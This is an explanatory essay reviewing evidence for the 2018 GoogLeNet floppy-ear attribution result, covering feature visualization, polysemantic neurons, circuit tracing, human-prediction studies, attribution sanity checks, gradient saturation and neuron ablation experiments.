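The buzzsaw edit is very specific. The enemy edit is a little less so, since failures caused by enemies moving right rose from about 12 levels to 97, perhaps because enemies can change direction. Neither edit caused complete blindness. The buzzsaw edit raised buzzsaw failures by about 12 percentage points, 39% of the roughly 32-point increase from making buzzsaws invisible. Repeating the edit raised that share to about 50% at most before it damaged other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

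This shows that attribution combined with factorization can find features that a network uses, but not that the 2018 ear attributions were accurate, since the network, attribution method and task were all different. It also suggests caution about a future ear experiment. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, as well as snout and fur detectors, so deleting one ear channel might change very little even if its attribution were correct.

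Another problem in the CoinRun study was that the buzzsaw feature sometimes had a positive attribution, as if buzzsaws made success more likely. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlated features are responsible. Suppose that coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level, and that seeing the end should raise the estimate by 2%. The network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for coins and subtract 1% for walls, with much the same result. Floppy ears and dog snouts are also correlated, so an ear channel's attribution of 1.2 might partly reflect how training happened to divide the credit among dog features.

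Feature visualization produced only clouds of colour for this network, so Hilton and colleagues used patches of game images instead. They suspect that interpretable features need varied training data, though they call this hypothesis "highly unproven". When two researchers judged the features of agents trained on different numbers of levels, the average share they found interpretable rose from 20% with 100 levels to 84% with 100,000. If the hypothesis is right, ImageNet's variety might help explain why GoogLeNet's neurons are so easy to interpret.

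### Polysemantic neurons

In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of GoogLeNet's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are a large part of why the rest are hard to understand. The standard example is unit 4e:55, channel 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Its feature visualizations show whiskers and eyes, shiny car fronts, and furry legs as separate things, not a subtle visual property that all three share.

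Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relationships. This is less of a problem for attribution on a single photograph, because a person can often see which meaning applies. For example, if the photograph shows a cat and no car, neuron 4e:55 is presumably responding to the cat.

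Olah and colleagues found that mixed4c contains a clean car detector, with windows above wheels. In the next layer, mixed4d, the layer behind the ear result, the network spreads the car feature over several channels that mostly detect dogs instead of keeping a separate detector. *Zoom In* calls this superposition and explains it geometrically. A space with $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but exponentially many at nearly right angles. A layer can therefore store more features than it has neurons, and later layers can tell dogs and cars apart as long as the two rarely appear together. *Zoom In* doesn't say whether these dog channels include any floppy-ear detectors, but a channel whose picture shows an ear could still carry part of the car feature.

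One response is to split such a channel into separate ones. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) do this for ResNet-50, a later image classifier, in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their work is similar to the 2018 study but does not build on it, and they cite the 2017 article on feature visualization but not the 2018 one. They use the same product of activation and gradient as the 2018 study to measure how much each channel in one layer contributes to a channel in the next.

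Channel 1660 in the network's last convolutional layer matters for both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". Hesse and colleagues averaged the contributions to this channel over each class's training images and compared the two lists. The lists had a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 would mean they had the same proportions. This was below the researchers' threshold of 0.5, so they counted the channel as polysemantic. Two dog breeds that share a real dog feature should give much more similar lists.

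They then made two copies of the channel and deleted the clock-related inputs from one and the cauliflower-related inputs from the other. A third copy subtracts what the first two share, which leaves the network's output unchanged. Across all the channels they split in this layer, the copy meant for a concept had 114% or 125% of the original activation on images of that concept, and the other copy had −9% or −21%. The method handles two concepts at a time and relies on class labels and hand-chosen thresholds. Comparing inputs could still help check whether an ear channel also detects cars.

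### Learned features, and a return to neurons

Most researchers instead replaced neurons with features learned by sparse autoencoders and similar networks. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses such features to explain language models made by the AI company Anthropic. Carter and Olah, who both worked on the 2018 article, are co-authors.

Their tool, a cross-layer transcoder, learns to reproduce the output of a language model's neurons using features that are mostly inactive at any given moment. The largest version has 30 million features. For one prompt, they draw an "attribution graph", in which the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

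$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The direct effect of one feature on the next is again an activation multiplied by a gradient, but here the researchers deliberately make it exactly linear. They do this by holding the model's attention patterns (which determine how information moves between words) and its normalization fixed at their values for the prompt. In the graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", features for the individual words activate features for their initials, which in turn support the answer "DAG".

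However, the graph describes a substitute for the model. When the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model replaced its neurons, the resulting model gave the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts. The graphs therefore include error terms for whatever the features miss. Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by suppressing or boosting features in the original model. The effects are mostly in the predicted direction, but the predictions are much less accurate many layers later. Each graph also applies to only one prompt, much as the 2018 attributions applied to only one photograph.

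Later circuits research identified another limitation that applies to the floppy-ear detectors. A feature with zero activation gets zero attribution, even if its absence decided the answer. In one example, a language model answers a question because other features have switched off its "can't answer" features. If the absence of some feature contributed to the "Labrador retriever" prediction, the 2018 figure could not show it.

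Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether learned features were necessary. Their paper cites *Zoom In* but not the 2018 article, so it is another similar study rather than a follow-up. Earlier comparisons had measured neurons after the next set of weights had mixed their outputs. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, and got circuits about 100 times smaller.

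Their main test is whether the model chooses "is" or "are" to match a subject. They rank neurons by attribution, keep the top ones, and set all the others to their average activations. If $m$ is the difference between the two verbs' logits, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full difference. They also do the reverse and remove only the circuit, which should bring the score down to 0. With an improved attribution method, about 200 neurons came close to passing both tests, roughly matching learned features. For the ear result, the equivalent of $m$ would be the Labrador logit minus the tiger-cat logit.

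Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Out of 257 neurons with high attributions, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five groups changed the model's top answer. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capitals of other states. Changing the sixth group, "state", did not change the top answer, despite the group's high attributions.

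The neurons' descriptions fit their roles only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group mainly responds to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group supports words ending in "un". The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

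## Experiments that test feature visualization and attribution

The ear result assumes that the feature visualizations show what the channels respond to and that the attributions reflect how the channels affect the class scores. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raised doubts about both assumptions in 2018, in a section on how far to trust its displays. Other researchers have since tested both techniques, though mostly on other neurons and often on other networks.

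### What people can predict from the pictures

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" relies on checks from the previous year's article to defend its feature visualizations. For that article, the researchers optimized images without a second network, and looked at both photographs and varied optimized images for the same neuron. They concluded that many of GoogLeNet's neurons correspond to meaningful ideas, though polysemantic neurons do not. In their view, it can be useful to think of a neuron as an ear detector even if it is imperfect.

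All of these checks depend on a researcher judging that pictures make sense. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues measured whether feature visualizations help people predict how a GoogLeNet channel will respond. Participants saw reference images that activate a channel very strongly and very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. With feature visualizations as references, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs as references, they chose correctly 92% of the time and gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

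Participants did only slightly better on channels the researchers had picked for their clear visualizations than on random ones, and the difference was not significant. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than novices. One condition in that experiment was much closer to the ear figure, which shows one picture per channel. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, their accuracy was 65% with visualizations and 73% with photographs.

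The task probably favours photographs, because the images to be judged are also photographs. It also doesn't test the main argument for optimization, which is that it separates what causes a channel to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. Someone who sees nine photographs of dogs can pick out a tenth dog without knowing that the channel responds only to the ears.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether feature visualizations help people understand what causes a GoogLeNet channel to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activates the channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covering a different part. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still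 activated the channel more. For a floppy-ear detector, this should be the copy in which the ear is visible, but a person who thought the channel detected snouts could easily choose the other one.

The researchers sampled channels from nine layers and tested five groups of 50 online workers, each with different reference images or none. Workers with no references were right 60% of the time. Feature visualizations raised this to 67% or 68% (the paper gives both figures). Photographs, a mixture of photographs and visualizations, and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch all gave 66% or 67%. Choosing the copy that hides less of the main object would have scored about 63%. The two lead authors also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online workers, so a lack of effort or expertise doesn't explain the low scores.

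These averages combine very different results for different channels. One that seemed to respond to a yellow-and-black pattern was easy, while for most channels people did little better than chance. The ear channels might be among the easy ones. The square also covers about a sixth of an image of GoogLeNet's input size, so it could hide an eye along with an ear. Still, the result undermines the argument that optimized pictures reveal causes better than photographs do. A picture of a floppy ear is not enough to establish that the ear, rather than the head around it, activates the channel. Covering only the ear in many photographs and measuring the channel's activation would be a more direct check.

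### Whether GoogLeNet is unusually easy to interpret

The 2018 study used GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared GoogLeNet with eight other image classifiers by having people choose between two new photographs. They tested 84 randomly selected units in each network and collected 76,000 responses that passed their quality checks.

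None of the other networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, although some had over ten times as many parameters or were trained on 400 million images. But the differences were small and mostly not significant. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on all nine networks. With feature visualizations, a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately misleading images did significantly better than every other network except GoogLeNet.

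This is weak evidence that GoogLeNet is special, and its good results may come partly from the method. Researchers had developed feature visualization mainly on GoogLeNet, and the 2023 study readjusted two important settings for each unit but could not redo every design choice. The study also sampled GoogLeNet only at the outputs of its modules, while it sampled more kinds of layers in other convolutional networks.

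Much of people's success depended on the use of extreme examples. For two versions of ResNet-50, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most strongly activating test photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy with feature visualizations fell almost to chance, even though these activations are still very strong. They did not repeat this test on GoogLeNet. If the result also holds for GoogLeNet, a picture of what activates an ear channel most may be a poor guide to what the channel does in an ordinary photograph.

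### Networks with misleading pictures

A network's feature visualizations can also be unrelated to how it processes photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by modifying GoogLeNet. Optimized images look so unlike photographs that a small added classifier can tell the two apart with over 99% accuracy. The researchers used this classifier to switch a unit between two behaviours, so that it could respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed a donut. Replacing the visualizations for the entire final layer this way lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they made all 512 channels in a layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

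Geirhos and colleagues also ran an experiment on an unmodified GoogLeNet, which is more relevant to the 2018 study because there is no reason to think that anyone tampered with the network used there. For each class, they compared the activations caused by photographs of the class with those caused by the feature visualization of its final-layer unit. They scaled the similarity so that 1 matches the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 matches the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations for photographs of cats were about as similar to those for the "cat" visualization as to those for photographs of pizza.

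Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That seems too strong for ear detectors. They tested visualizations of whole classes, not of hidden channels, because only in the final layer is it certain what each unit should respond to. Some dissimilarity between how networks process visualizations and natural images is also expected, because the technique is meant to leave out backgrounds and other accompanying features. The researchers accept this for simple features such as edges, but argue that a good visualization of a cat should activate the same detectors for parts of objects as a real cat does. That demand is reasonable, and the visualizations did not meet it in most of the middle layers.

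They also proved a limit on what such pictures can guarantee. Feature visualization looks for the images with the highest and lowest activation, but a function's extremes reveal little about its values in between. Let $f$ be a unit's activation as a function of the image, and let $D$ be any rule for predicting activations from the two extreme images and their values. There is then always a possible unit $f$ for which

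$$\max_x \,|f(x) - D(x)| \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

A person could do as well by ignoring the pictures and always guessing the midpoint. This is a worst case that trained networks may rarely reach. The researchers recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and they advise combining it with photographs and other methods.

### Sanity checks for attribution

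*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* was more cautious about attribution. It acknowledged recent evidence that many attribution methods were unreliable, and considered whether the whole idea might be flawed, since an output can depend on interactions between inputs that a list of separate contributions can't capture. It argued that attribution between adjacent layers is sound because the relationship between them is essentially linear. For layers further apart, the researchers wrote that in their experience attribution to high-level features was "much more consistent" than attribution to the input, but they gave no measurements. The ear result depends on this second argument, because three modules separate mixed4d from the final layer.

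Seven months later, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two tests that any attribution method should pass:

- **Randomizing the weights.** They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down. An attribution map that stays the same cannot be describing what the network learned.
- **Randomizing the labels.** They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

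Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the weight-randomization test. GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, so it is closer to the 2018 method than most pixel maps are. Guided backpropagation, which produces attractively sharp maps by discarding negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of a simple edge detector.

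The results were mixed for the product of input and gradient, which is the 2018 formula applied to pixels instead of hidden activations. For a photograph of a bird, the product still showed the bird's outline after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, because the image is one of the two factors. But the signs became scrambled, and a rank correlation that took them into account fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

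In a hidden layer, a map of an ear channel's attributions would presumably also be concentrated on the ear even if the weights above that layer were random, because the channel is active there. So a map that highlights the ear is poor evidence that the attribution is correct. The ear figure relies mainly on signed numbers, which should depend on the learned weights. But Adebayo and colleagues did not test channel attributions, and a method can be sensitive to the weights and still be inaccurate.

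Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the failures came from the choice of images. If a photograph contains a single centred object, even a random network's map may highlight it and so look correct. They made pairs of images, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one, so it passed the sanity check. They took this as a sign that the tests may be too weak to show which methods are better. The photograph of a puppy and a kitten has the same advantage as their pairs, because the correct attributions for the two classes should differ.

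### Two redundant ear detectors

An attribution method can pass every sanity check and still be wrong about a particular neuron. Suppose that two floppy-ear detectors have activations $a$ and $b$, and that together they add the following amount to the Labrador score:

$$y = 3 - \max(0,\; 3 - a - b)$$

Evidence of ears raises the score until it reaches 3, and further evidence has no effect. GoogLeNet could easily compute something like this with two of its ordinary layers.

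Let $a = b = 2$. Then $3 - a - b$ is −1, so the maximum is 0 and $y$ is 3. A small change to either activation leaves $y$ at 3, so both gradients are zero, and the 2018 formula gives each detector an attribution of $2 \times 0 = 0$. The formula attributes all of $y$ to the constant $\beta_c$, even though removing one detector lowers $y$ to 2 and removing both lowers it to 0.

This problem is known as gradient saturation. Integrated gradients, the method later used in the CoinRun study, handles it better. As both activations grow from zero to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first three quarters of the path and 0 after that, so the method attributes $2 \times 0.75 = 1.5$ to each detector. If the detectors are instead switched on one at a time, whichever comes first raises $y$ by 2, and the other adds only 1. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls this "path-dependence" and suggests that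 displays could show how large it is.

| Method | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient (2018) | 0 | 0 |
| Remove only this detector | 1 | 1 |
| Switch on $a$, then $b$ | 2 | 1 |
| Switch on $b$, then $a$ | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The 2018 formula can also overstate the detectors' effects. If the score needs both detectors, as in $y = \max(0,\, a + b - 3)$, $y$ is 1 at the same activations and each detector gets an attribution of 2. But removing either or both lowers $y$ by only 1.

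The three Labrador channels in the ear figure have attributions of 1.22 to 1.32, so the network was not completely saturated with respect to them. It might have been partly saturated, in which case the ears matter more than these values indicate. Saturation could also have kept other ear detectors out of the figure. Testing this would require removing the ear channels separately and together, and rerunning the network each time.

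### Removing easily interpreted neurons

In the same month as the ear result, researchers at DeepMind published experiments of this kind on other networks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, investigated whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more than neurons with no obvious preference. They measured each unit's selectivity as

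$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. Then they set one unit at a time to zero, treating a whole channel as a unit in convolutional networks, and recorded how much the network's overall error on test images rose.

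A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. The correlation between the two was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in a convolutional network for ten classes of small images, the latter mostly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a blog post by Morcos and Barrett (2018), summarized this as "cat neurons" being no more important than confusing ones. The paper warned that methods which look for a unit's ideal input, as feature visualization does, might be misleading, but noted that it had measured selectivity for classes, not features. An ear is a feature that many classes share, so the warning may not apply to ear detectors.

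An average over all classes can also hide large effects on a few of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that classifies 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23% for "youth hostel" and 15% for "bedroom". For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10% in at least one class. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the effect somewhat, but in the paper's examples the damaged classes matched what the unit appeared to detect. Removing a more selective unit also tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class.

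Zhou and colleagues then removed several units together, choosing them one at a time by which removal most lowered accuracy on a given class. Removing five lowered that class's accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by over 40%, while removing random units had almost no effect. This is the most encouraging early ablation result for the ear claim, because it suggests that removing GoogLeNet's floppy-ear channels could noticeably reduce its accuracy on certain dog breeds, even if its overall accuracy hardly changed.

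A small effect would be harder to interpret. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that removing single units can be misleading when other units do the same job. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) cites several studies in which networks could still recognize a concept after losing neurons that were highly selective for it.

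### Contributions of hidden neurons in ResNet-50

More recent work has used attribution to choose which channels to remove. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each hidden channel of ResNet-50 contributed to its top class score for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They mainly used integrated gradients, and describe the product of activation and gradient as prone to noise.

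In every layer Melander and colleagues examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and some strongly active channels lowered the score. Both findings support the decision in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" to go beyond semantic dictionaries, which rank neurons by activation alone. In early layers, a channel that raised the score a lot at some positions tended to lower it a lot at others. This link was weaker in later layers, where individual channels had more consistent effects. That fits the 2018 researchers' impression that attribution is steadier for high-level features, although Melander and colleagues did not compare the accuracy of attributions at different depths.

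They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find sets of channels that tend to act together, and removed the channels in the sets most closely associated with a class. For "black widow", removing about 2% of a layer's channels greatly reduced the network's accuracy on that spider but left other classes largely unaffected. Across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the network stopped recognizing a class after fewer removals when channels were chosen by their contributions rather than their activations. The method also worked on a vision transformer, though less well.

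This is good evidence that attribution can find hidden channels that a classification depends on. But the experiment chose its sets of channels using thousands of images and a more robust formula, whereas the ear figure uses one photograph and the product of activation and gradient. The experiment also removed channels in groups, so it didn't check whether the contribution calculated for any single channel was the right size.
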